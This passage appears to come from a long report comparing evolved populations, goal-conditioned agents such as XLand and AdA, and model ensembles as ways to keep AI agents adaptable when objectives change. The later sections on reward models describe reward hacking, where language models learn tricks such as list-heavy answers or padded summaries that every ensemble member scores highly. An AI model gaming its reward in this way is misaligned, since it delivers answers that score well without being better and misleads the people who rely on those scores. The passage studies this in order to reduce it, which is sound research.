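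This kind of preparation works only if a new goal breaks down into the same parts as the old ones. In Parter and colleagues' circuits, every related goal has the form f(g(x, y), h(w, z)). One part of the circuit deals only with x and y, another deals only with w and z, and a last part combines their results. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four binary inputs, less than 1 per cent, have this form.

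Goals can also look more alike than they are. The function (x XOR w) OR (y XOR z) uses the same operations as G₁ and only pairs the inputs differently, but it doesn't have the required form. A lineage that has always handled x together with y would have to rebuild much of its circuit to compute it.

Suppose past managers of a cleaning robot have varied its speed, its noise limit and the floors it cleans. A lineage that evolved under those changes should cope well with a request to clean a new combination of floors quietly. It has no such advantage if people ask the robot to stop throwing away papers they still need, because that request changes what counts as mess in every room and at every speed.

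This is especially a problem when designers discover that the objective was wrong from the start. Anything that stayed the same through all the past goals, such as a mistaken reward for using bleach, is likely to become fixed in the lineage's structure. To prepare a lineage for a correction, designers have to vary the part they might later correct, so they have to suspect beforehand that it could be wrong.

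### Whether changing goals are necessary

This argument depends much less on variety than the case for a reserve does. Parter and colleagues found less genetic variation in populations with changing goals than in those with fixed goals, and the variation fell further as they added goals. They attribute the rapid adaptation to the changes available within each individual. Kouvaris and colleagues went further and represented the whole population by a single genotype, keeping a mutation whenever it improved fitness. These results support varying the goal during training, but don't show that designers need a population of different agents. Training one agent on many tasks might give a similar benefit.

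Networks may become more modular and evolvable even if the goal doesn't change. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) selected networks for both performance and low connection costs. These networks became significantly more modular and more evolvable than networks selected for performance alone, without any selection for future adaptability.

One of the original experiments has also been difficult to reproduce. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an eight-pixel image. The goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on either side, and the networks developed a separate module for each side. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, reports in *Introduction* that its own networks did not form separate modules under either fixed or changing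 goals, across many settings. The team used a simpler rule for choosing parents and didn't try the circuit experiment, so this is not an exact refutation.

The team suspects that switching repeatedly between the same two goals selects for networks fine-tuned to that one switch. A tangled network can be better at a switch it has made hundreds of times than a modular network that could handle many different ones. The team therefore proposed drawing goals from a large set with shared subgoals and never repeating one. Parter and colleagues' contests on unfamiliar goals suggest that their circuits learned more than the old switches, but the doubt remains for neural networks, and most AI agents are neural networks.

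Readiness to change can also disappear. Parter and colleagues took circuits that had evolved under changing goals, held the goal constant and added a slight penalty for circuits with more than ten gates. Within a few tens of generations, the circuits had lost much of their capacity for useful variation. Adaptable circuits tend to need extra gates, so selection replaces them with more compact ones when the goal stays constant. A company whose objective has been stable for years would need to keep practising changes, or store a copy of the lineage from before the objective settled.

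### How often to change the conditions

Kouvaris and colleagues varied how often the target changed in runs of 24 million generations. When it changed every two generations, the network ended up producing a compromise creature that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million, the network could produce only the first target. When it changed every 40,000, the network could produce all three.

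Milano and colleagues found a similar pattern with agents that control a moving cart. The cart carries two hinged poles of different lengths, and a small neural network pushes it back and forth to keep them upright. The track's slope and friction vary from trial to trial, as do the starting positions and speeds.

Each agent's fitness was its average score over a batch of trials. In some runs the batch stayed the same, in others it changed every generation, and in others it changed every 100 generations. Each run had a budget of 50 million trials. Afterwards, the researchers tested the best agents on 1,000 random trials without letting them evolve further.

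With the best settings for each schedule, the agents scored about 659 out of 1,000 when the batch stayed the same, 710 when it changed every generation and 760 when it changed every 100 generations. Further runs showed no significant difference between intervals from 10 to 200 generations, but the agents did worse when the batch changed every generation or at intervals of 500 generations or more.

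Once agents can handle a constant batch, they face little selection pressure to keep changing. But if the batch changes every generation, a useful mutation may disappear before selection can spread it and build on it. To check this explanation, Milano and colleagues compared the best agent with its ancestor from 100 generations earlier on 729 trials, and counted the trials that only one of the two could complete. Behaviour changed most in the runs with an intermediate interval, as did genes in a comparison of agents 500 generations apart. The correlation between the rate of change and performance was about 0.5, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

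They also considered whether changing batches simply gave populations more chances to encounter helpful conditions. They took populations from the intermediate runs and evolved copies of each in 100 different environments, but found none that gave an unusual boost.

The goal in these experiments was always to keep the poles upright. Because the agents had to cope immediately, the test measured how robust their behaviour was, not how quickly their descendants could adapt. Milano and colleagues point out that preserving diversity matters when a population has to adapt over several generations, but not necessarily when agents have to work at once.

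The best interval between goal changes also depends on the system. Parter and colleagues' circuits did well with 20 generations, while Kouvaris and colleagues' gene network needed thousands. Real objectives won't change on a convenient schedule, so designers would have to invent the changes and find a suitable rate by experiment.

### Evolving the ability to learn

Even a highly evolvable lineage takes at least a generation to respond to a new goal. An agent that can learn may respond within its own lifetime. Learning can also affect how the agent's lineage evolves, which is now called the Baldwin effect after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, one of the people who proposed it in 1896.

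Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the classic demonstration in a 1987 paper, *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each agent has 20 connections, and a gene sets each one correctly, sets it wrongly or leaves it for the agent to learn. An agent succeeds only when all 20 are correct, so having 19 correct is no better than having none. Without learning, selection cannot favor one agent over another until a mutation produces the single correct combination out of 1,048,576.

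An agent that learns guesses the settings of its open connections up to 1,000 times and stops if it succeeds. Its fitness is 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of guesses it has left. An agent with ten correct connections and ten open ones has about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with about 86 per cent for one with eleven correct and nine open. Selection can therefore favour each step towards the answer, and correct settings spread through the population even though no agent passes on what it learned.

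But as evolution fixes more connections, agents have less left to learn. If the correct setting of one connection later reversed, an agent with that connection open could still succeed, but an agent born with the old setting would fail however long it guessed. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, many connections stayed open because there was little pressure to fix the last few. An agent with two open connections needs only about four guesses, so its fitness is about 19.9, compared with 20 for an agent born with every connection correct.

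When goals keep changing, selection is more likely to preserve the ability to learn. *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* (Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated organisms had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. New foods appeared abruptly each season. When the experiment penalized connections in the organisms' networks, the networks evolved separate modules, and the organisms learned new foods faster and forgot less about old ones.

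### Tests on more recent agents

Some research uses evolutionary ideas to retrain a single agent after a drastic change. In *Survival of the Fittest* (2024), Paul and Deshmukh treat the actions available in each situation as a population. An action's share of the population is the probability that the agent will choose it, and its fitness is the return that the agent can expect after taking it. In each round, the method updates the policy π as follows:

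new π(s, a) = π(s, a) f(s, a) / Σ π(s, a′) f(s, a′)

Here f(s, a) is the fitness of action a in situation s, and the sum covers all the actions available in that situation. Suppose turning left has an expected return of 300 and turning right 100. If the agent starts by choosing each half the time, it turns left 75 per cent of the time after one round, 90 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. The new policy starts by giving every action an equal chance, so no useful action is left out at the start. While the new policy develops, the agent partly follows its old one, but less so in each round.

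Paul and Deshmukh tested the method on small grid worlds after adding walls, lava, holes or cliffs. It generally reached a good policy in fewer steps than standard reinforcement learning methods, whether those started from scratch or from the old policy. In the world with walls and lava, the next-best methods needed up to ten times as many steps. However, one method that started from the old policy beat it on the easiest cliff course.

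These are good results for adapting to a new layout, but they aren't evidence for evolving a population of agents, because there is only one agent. Its goal, to reach a destination or deliver a passenger, also stayed the same. The method works only where the agent has a limited list of situations and actions.

Leuzzi and colleagues changed the goal while evolving neural networks to control a swarm of five simulated robots, all running the same network. A robot earned one point for picking up a box of the target colour and two more for delivering it, but lost a point for picking up a box of the wrong colour. After a number of generations, the target colour changed, so picking up a box of the old colour lost the swarm a point instead of earning one.

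To see how much of the old skill remained, the researchers looked for the network in the population that did best on the old colour, and also tested the network that was now best on the new colour. The population still contained networks that were good at the old colour, which helped it readapt when that colour returned. But the best network for the new colour had forgotten the old one almost completely. Adding a rule against forgetting helped, but somewhat reduced performance on the new colour.

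This differs from Parter and colleagues' circuits, in which each genome was only a mutation or two away from meeting the old goal. One possible reason is that the circuits went through about 5,000 goal switches, while the swarm's entire evolution lasted several hundred generations. If an objective changes only a few times, the old skills may survive in different members of the population without ever combining in one adaptable agent.

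Mutation rates can evolve too. In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) built networks that produce their own mutated copies and pass on their mutation rates. Populations of these networks adapted quickly and reliably after sudden changes in two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. In a walking task, they reduced their own variation as they approached a good solution. This is efficient while the task stays the same, but it may leave less variation to draw on if the task changes.

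*Habitats* includes a more direct test on new objectives. Language models write a series of reward programs for a simple card environment, and a new policy trains on each one. A reward program and its policy survive only if the policy beats random play and no other policy in the population does better on that reward. The researchers chose ten other objectives before evolution began and kept them out of the process.

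To test what the population had gained, the researchers froze 15 of the surviving policies and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 episodes of training on a new objective, the controller won more often than controllers using equally large libraries of policies from two simpler methods. It also beat policies trained from scratch on that objective for 20,000 episodes. The comparison doesn't count the training needed to build the library, so the training saved depends on how many new objectives the library is used for.

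All ten objectives used the same nine card actions, such as drawing, playing and discarding, so the old policies were likely to contain useful pieces. The policies didn't evolve to become easier to change, and they stayed frozen during the test. The advantage came from a varied set of skills and a controller that learned to combine them, guided by a reliable score for each new objective.

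## The case for one broadly trained agent

In most of the experiments so far, training builds the objective into the agent, so a new objective requires a new agent. Designers can instead give the network the goal as an input, along with its observations, and train it on many goals so that it learns to pursue whichever one the input describes. Researchers call this a goal-conditioned agent. Designers can then change its objective by changing the input, without altering the agent.

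If this works, a reserve loses most of its value. In the bet-hedging example, where each success left 2.2 copies, the best mix of fast and quiet robots grew by 0.115 per generation on the log scale. Robots that receive the managers' request before they start work can all do the right thing, so their lineage grows by log 2.2, or 0.788, per generation.

However, the request may be garbled, or every copy may misread it in the same way. If that happens in 5 per cent of generations, a lineage that always obeys dies out the first time, while one that keeps a twentieth of its agents on the other task grows by 0.590. As before, a lineage doesn't need to hedge against mistakes that each copy makes independently. The case for a single agent therefore depends on how rarely all its copies do the wrong task at once.

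### Changing the goal halfway through

The most direct test comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, coloured objects and other players. A goal in XLand is a logical formula that combines simple relations, such as holding the purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight, drawn from a set of about 200. For example, an agent might meet a goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or by being near the yellow sphere while watching an opponent who isn't holding it. The agent earns one point for each time step in which the formula is true, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Formulas with three alternatives of three relations each allow more than 10¹⁸ goals.

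The agent receives an image from its own viewpoint, a sense of whether it is holding something, and the formula, but it never sees its reward. One part of the network summarises what the agent has seen so far without access to the goal, and another part uses the goal to pick out what matters in that summary. The network also estimates how much reward each alternative in the formula would bring. In one episode, the agent was looking for a way to carry a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. It put the pyramid next to the sphere instead, which satisfied another alternative.

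The researchers tested how the agent handles a changed goal by running 500 tasks for one and a half times the usual length. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, which were not scored, and a different goal for the remaining 900, which were. In a comparison run, they also wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed. The two scores were almost exactly the same, even though the goal shown to the agent had never changed during a training episode. The old goal had no measurable effect on the later score, and the agent apparently gained little from having had 450 steps to look around.

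Unlike most experiments on robustness, this one replaced the objective itself, but the change was an easy one. Each goal was a single relation, the other players stood still, and both goals came from a language the agent had practised with in hundreds of thousands of games. Earlier training may also have helped. In the first two of its five rounds, the agent earned reward alternately for making its goal true and for making it false, while the displayed goal stayed the same.

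If designers discover that they specified the goal badly, a goal-conditioned agent is easier to correct. It will pursue a wrong formula just as it would a right one, but because it trained on a vast number of formulas, the designers can enter a different one. They can't do this with a population bred for bleach consumption, which has no input for a goal. As with lineages evolved under changing goals, the advantage disappears if the same mistake was present throughout training, such as a faulty test for whether two objects are near each other.

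### Working out an unfamiliar task

An agent that knows its goal may still have to work out how to reach it. DeepMind's later agent AdA, the subject of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), has to discover how its surroundings behave. Its version of XLand adds rules, some of them hidden. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and other objects appear in their place. The agent attempts the same task several times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so it can store what it learns about the task only in memory.

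AdA's score rose with further attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, although the players complained of lag. In one of these tasks, combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear. AdA tried combinations until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently on later attempts.

Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger network. This is good evidence for the "enough tasks" part of the argument. But AdA failed at a task that people could do, in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

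Unlike the earlier agent, AdA receives the reward from the previous step as an input, so it could learn the wrong behaviour within minutes if the score is faulty. Its goal also stayed the same from one attempt to the next, so its quick learning is stronger evidence that it can adapt to unfamiliar rules than that it can adapt to a changed goal.

Language-model agents take their goals as ordinary text, so the goals aren't limited to a fixed list of relations, and a user can replace one mid-job with a single sentence. Some of these agents also set their own goals. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, generates its own sequence of challenges and stores the skills that work.

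The wider vocabulary brings back an ambiguity that XLand had removed by stating goals as formulas that are either true or false of a room. An instruction such as "clean quietly" doesn't specify how quiet is quiet enough, or whether last week's instruction about speed still applies. Sheth and colleagues warn that, in systems that keep exploring new situations, earlier guidance can become outdated and initial alignment training may not carry over. Researchers could adapt XLand's test to measure how well a language-model agent switches goals. They would change the instruction halfway through a job, then give the same half-finished job to a fresh copy that has seen only the new instruction. If the fresh copy does better, the old goal is still influencing the first to some extent.

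### The populations behind a single agent

Training that produces a single agent can still use a population along the way. The final XLand agent came from a population, as did some other strong agents of the period. The methods differ in what they vary and in how much of that variety remains when training ends.

| Method | What varies | What selection decides | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Network weights and training settings | Which networks the program overwrites with copies of better ones | The best network |
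| AlphaStar's league | Opponents, and whom each one trains to beat | How often the main agents face each opponent | One network for each of the game's three sides |
| POET | Obstacle courses and the walkers that train on them | Which courses multiply, and which walker occupies each | Many pairs of course and walker |

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) trains between 10 and 80 networks in parallel in its reinforcement learning tests. Each network starts with its own random weights and training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step. Every one to ten million steps, the program ranks the networks by recent score. In one version, it overwrites a network in the bottom fifth with the weights and settings of one from the top fifth, multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and resumes training.

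A toy example shows why the copying helps. Two learners start at the point (0.9, 0.9) and try to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), but one can reduce only x and the other only y. Alone, each ends up with 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one's position every four steps and slightly changes its own direction of search, they reach the maximum of 1.2. The learners are compared on the quantity the designers care about, even though their gradient steps follow an imperfect substitute for it.

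When 40 networks learned three-dimensional maze and memory games with the method, the best agent's average score was 106 per cent of human performance, compared with 93 per cent for the best of 40 networks trained with random settings and no copying. On four Atari games, the method raised the average from 147 to 181 per cent.

The networks in these populations differ mostly in how they learn, and the differences don't last. When Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of the networks in two of their experiments, they found that every final network in each experiment descended from a single initial one. This isn't a failure, since the method is meant to find one good network, but it means such a population isn't a reserve of varied networks.

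In XLand, the choice of training tasks mattered much more than the competition between agents in population-based training, which adjusted how hard each agent's tasks were. When Stooke and colleagues replaced population-based training with eight agents whose settings stayed fixed, the best agent's score at the 10th percentile of its tasks fell by about 20 per cent. When they removed the filter that discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard, that score fell by about 65 per cent.

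XLand's designers also changed their selection rule partway through training. For the first two generations, they favoured agents that scored at least once in as many tasks as possible. This produced an agent that scored in 91 per cent of test tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was only 23 per cent of the reference score. From the third generation on, they selected for how well agents scored. Each new population learned partly by imitating the single best agent of the previous one, and the third soon overtook that agent on the new measure. By the fifth generation, the 10th-percentile score was 82 per cent. In this case, one broad agent was enough to start from when the selection rule changed, without keeping others from its generation.

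AdA's designers dropped population-based training. Their most effective training method selected tasks rather than agents. It kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room to improve, and a new task could enter only by replacing the lowest-ranked one. This weakens the claim that a population of agents is necessary, even if only during training.

### Opponents that find the weak points

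AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the war game StarCraft II, shows how training against varied opponents can help. No strategy in the game beats every other, so an agent that trains only against itself can keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind's 2019 paper *AlphaStar* compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock switches to paper, then to scissors and eventually back to rock, forgetting at each step how to beat the strategies it has abandoned.

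In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues replaced this with a league of 12 learners, all of which began by imitating human games. Three were main agents, one for each of the three races a player can choose. They practised against themselves and past members of the league, and more often against the opponents that tended to beat them. Three "main exploiters" trained only against the current main agents, looking for flaws. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses common to the whole league. From time to time, the program saved a copy of each learner as a permanent opponent and could reset the exploiters to the original imitator so that they would try something else. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players.

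In a smaller experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540 on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters too raised it to 1,824. On the usual reading of the scale, the last group would win about five games in six against the first. In another comparison, plain self-play produced almost as high a rating as a mixture of self-play and past opponents, 1,519 against 1,540. But its lowest win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture, so an agent can have a high average rating and still have lost skills it once had.

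According to Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind revealed in January 2019 was a set of complementary agents, chosen to be hard to exploit as a group. By October, DeepMind had chosen instead to use one network for each StarCraft II race, which ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. During training, an extra input describing the opening strategy of a human game had helped a single network hold many strategies, and much of the variety once spread across the group was now inside each network.

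The league also offers some evidence that old agents lose their value. Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mixture of all the players so far would be hardest to exploit, and it consisted mostly of recent players. One player entered the mixture on day 20 but had dropped out by day 25, when newer agents beat it completely. But the objective was always to win at StarCraft. An old player that is useless for winning might still suit somebody who wants a slower or gentler opponent.

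The final agent also had weak points. It played anonymously, so opponents couldn't study it over repeated games, and Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who advised the project, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters that take a goal as input were much better at finding flaws than AlphaStar's exploiters, so goal-conditioned agents and populations can evidently be combined.

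### Evolving the training ground

In POET, the environments evolve too. Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world of obstacle courses. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) sets out the steps. The program begins with one course and one walker, and each walker trains on its own course. Periodically, the program makes altered copies of some of the courses whose walkers score above a minimum, favouring novelty. It then tries every walker on every course. If a walker from another course does better than the course's own walker, a copy of the better one replaces it.

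The walkers learned to cross many courses that Wang and colleagues could not solve by training on them directly. A curriculum of increasingly difficult versions of the target course also failed on many of them. Apparently, a skill learned on one course sometimes prepared a walker for another, though nobody would have chosen it as a stepping stone. *Enhanced POET* (2020) cautions that the original test world was limited and that there was no general measure of open-ended progress.

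POET keeps its variety at the end, but as a collection of walkers, each with its own course, and none has to be good at everything. For someone who wants a single agent, the courses may be more useful than the walkers, because the agent can train on them. Stooke and colleagues similarly evolved worlds alongside an agent and used them to build XLand's evaluation tasks.

Evolution can also be used to find situations in which a finished agent fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this for TiZero, an agent trained to play simulated football, using a search method called MADRID. MADRID sorts situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in. For each area and each of several reference players, it stores the situation with the highest regret found so far, where regret is how far TiZero falls short of that reference player. In each round, it slightly alters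 a stored situation, estimates the regret again, and keeps the new version if the regret is higher. The search found varied weaknesses, including situations in which TiZero was caught offside.

This is usually an argument for the single agent, because designers can find its flaws and repair them without keeping substitutes. It also gives some support to keeping a reserve. High regret means that another available player handles the situation better, so each of those weaknesses already had a better substitute, though it is difficult to know when to switch to it.

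Samvelyan also trains one agent against varied opponents, using a method called MAESTRO. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments in which the learner has the most room to improve. In a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, the hardest pairing was not always the hardest opponent in the hardest environment, so choosing the two separately could have missed it. The thesis also applies evolutionary search to language models, and its methods have helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

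### One point of failure

Supporters of populations reply that a company running ten thousand copies of one agent has, in effect, one agent. When XLand's designers put a chasm between their agent and its target, for example, the agent fell in and stayed there, because no training world had contained a place it couldn't get out of. Every copy would do the same. A population trained only in those worlds might fall in too, however differently its members behaved elsewhere. Variety protects against this kind of failure only if some agents had different training or avoid edges for another reason.

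Training also limits which goals the agent can accept. XLand's relations concern spheres, floors and players, so nobody could ask the agent to leave the floor undamaged. An evolved reserve might contain an agent that avoids damage, but its owners couldn't identify that agent without a test for damage, which their goal language lacks.

Defenders of the single agent can answer that it doesn't have to handle every new task immediately. Stooke and colleagues gave their agent about 30 minutes of extra training on each of a set of hand-made tasks. Its average score rose from 39 to 77 per cent of the maximum, which was a point in every time step. Agents trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9 per cent. In one task, the agent had to lead another player to a particular floor, which it never managed before the extra training but did consistently afterwards. However, extra training requires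 a trustworthy reward for the new task and somewhere the agent can fail safely while it learns.

As Sheth and colleagues observe, tests of an evolving system's alignment go out of date as the system changes, whereas a fixed agent stays the same between inspections. But a goal-conditioned agent is fixed only in its weights. Its behavior still depends on the goal it is given, and no inspector can test 10¹⁸ goals.

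A fair test would give one broad agent and one varied population the same total training, then a new objective and the same small budget for adapting to it. If the broad agent recovered at least as fast even when the objective had unfamiliar parts, keeping a varied population in reserve would be hard to justify. If it did well only on new combinations of familiar parts, as the lineages with changing goals did, there would be a reason to keep agents with different histories.

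To check separately for shared failures, researchers could collect situations in which an evolved search makes the broad agent fail, then test the alternatives in them. Alternatives that mostly succeeded would be worth keeping, but those that failed in the same situations would be little better than more copies of the broad agent. Researchers could also change the objective without updating the goal input, as happens when customers' wishes change before anyone rewrites the instructions. The XLand agent would keep pursuing the old goal because it never sees a reward. A population under continuing selection could adapt if its score reflected the new objective.

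## The case for ensembles without evolution

When every copy of an agent makes the same mistakes, a simple remedy is to train several models separately and use them as an ensemble. Supporters of ensembles argue that disagreement between members protects a population, and that separate training produces this disagreement with fewer resources than evolution does.

The usual method, known as deep ensembles, comes from a 2017 paper by Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell. They trained the same kind of neural network several times, starting from different random parameters, and averaged the predictions. Each network reaches a slightly different solution, so they tend to make slightly different mistakes. An ensemble of ten takes ten training runs. The evolutionary experiment on energy costs needed about 60,000, although each was small.

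### How much averaging removes

Suppose N models each estimate how well a robot has cleaned a room. Each model's error averages zero over many rooms and has variance σ², the average of the squared error. Any two models' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Their covariance is therefore rσ².

To get the variance of the average error, add the covariances for every pairing of models, including each model with itself, and divide by N². The N pairings of a model with itself contribute σ² each, and the other N(N−1) contribute rσ² each:

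[Nσ² + N(N−1)rσ²] / N² = σ²(r + (1−r)/N)

With ten models and r = 0.6, the variance is σ²(0.6 + 0.4/10) = 0.64σ². Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below rσ², or 0.6σ² in this case.

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.44σ² | 0.68σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.37σ² | 0.64σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.31σ² | 0.60σ² |

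N models whose errors have pairwise correlation r are worth N/(1 + (N−1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.6, ten models are worth about 1.6. Adding ninety more would barely reduce the error, while halving the correlation would remove a large part of it.

The same variance limits how far a search can exploit the ensemble's mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) considers a system that generates K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If large errors are no more common than on a bell curve, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. This bound is about the same for ten models with r = 0.6 choosing among 32 candidates as for one model choosing among nine.

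### Turning disagreement into caution

An agent can also act on the disagreement itself. Suppose five separately trained models score two ways of cleaning a stained floor:

| Method | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 7 | 7.8 |
| Bleach | 6, 9, 10, 11, 14 | 10 | 6 | 6.6 |

A robot that chooses by the mean score uses bleach, while one that chooses by the lowest score, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, uses the mop. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one expression, −β log E[e^(−score/β)], where E is the average over the models' scores. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. For values in between, the expression is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. When developers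 train a language model, β sets the penalty for drifting from the model they started with. A smaller β gives the model more freedom to drift and therefore calls for a more cautious rule.

Averaging works better for scores than for actions. If half the members would steer left around a vase and half would steer right, averaging their steering sends the agent straight into it. So an ensemble of agents has to vote, pick one member, or stop and ask a person.

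Asking for help can take a lot of human time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine language models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models all agreed on 319 pairs and were right about 90.9 per cent of those. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1 per cent of the time. A person reviewing every disputed pair would have had to check two-thirds of the pairs, and would have seen about 251 of the majority's 280 mistakes but missed the 29 on which all nine models agreed.

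Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose three models score a cleaning job 7, 8 and 9. The true quality may be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or it may be 3, with errors of 4, 5 and 6. The models disagree by the same amount either way. In the ten-model example, the expected disagreement is 0.36σ², which is exactly the part of the error that averaging removes. It provides no information about the 0.64σ² that remains.

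Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The check misses cases where both models consistently get the answer backwards.

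### Combining members or replacing them

An ensemble combines its members' judgements when making a decision, and the members stay the same until somebody retrains them. In an evolving population, each member acts by itself, and the program replaces the weaker ones over time. The two structures therefore help with different kinds of change.

When the inputs shift but the goal stays the same, an ensemble can respond faster than an evolving population. Suppose the cleaning robot meets a pet for the first time. If its ten models disagree about what to do, it can stop before touching the animal. An evolving population learns to leave pets alone only after some robots have washed one and scored badly for it. But the ensemble offers no protection if all ten models make the same mistake, such as taking the pet for a dirty rug.

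If the managers change the objective from speed to quiet, the same ensemble is of little use. All ten models learned to value speed, so they agree and don't trigger a request for help. An evolving population can adapt once its fitness score rewards quiet, and it will adapt sooner if it still contains a quiet robot. Designers could put models with different objectives into an ensemble, but they would then be keeping a reserve in case the objective changes, and they would still need to know which model to follow.

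Neither an ensemble nor an evolved population reliably helps if the training score was wrong from the start. Ten models trained on a score that rewards bleach consumption will all recommend bleach, as would a population bred on that score. An ensemble can help when designers have several scores with different flaws, because a behaviour that exploits one score may do badly on the others. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on language models.

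### What happened with reward models

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which predicts how much people will approve of an answer. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. The language model then learns to give answers with high predicted approval, and it may find some that score well without being any better.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, so they could measure the true quality of each answer. The five smaller models learned from its preferences and differed only in their random seeds, which set their starting parameters and the order of the data. In some tests, the researchers also mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs, because human raters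 often disagree.

When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of reward models improved the final quality by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. True quality usually declines as the system chooses from more answers, but using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented this. Averaging the scores didn't prevent it when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the two successful methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

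These results were encouraging, but all five models shared the same pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) repeated pretraining five times with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each pretrained model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

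Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In one test, the researchers used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare it with a summary from the original language model. The chosen summary scored higher 85.3 per cent of the time when picked with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90 per cent with one whose members were pretrained separately.

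The paper's full title adds that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five tricks that every member of an ensemble rewarded. A model trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries and made them copy more of the original text. Training for accuracy made summaries shorter and led them to leave out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

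Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this partly to a weakness that the 2017 work on deep ensembles already identified. Ensembles can estimate their uncertainty well in borderline cases but underestimate it far from their training data. Optimisation pushes a language model towards such distant cases, where all the reward models may make the same extrapolation error.

Later theory supports both the benefit and the limit of ensembles. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble grows, training on it approaches the result of training on the true reward, provided its members' errors are unbiased. If the members share errors, reward hacking persists.

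Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from several families on arithmetic problems, with 32 candidate answers for each problem. Averaging the five models' scores reduced how much they overstated the answers' quality. It also selected a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a typical single model, but the candidates included a correct answer for about 37 per cent of the problems. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores selected clearly better answers than the plain mean.

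### Different companies, similar mistakes

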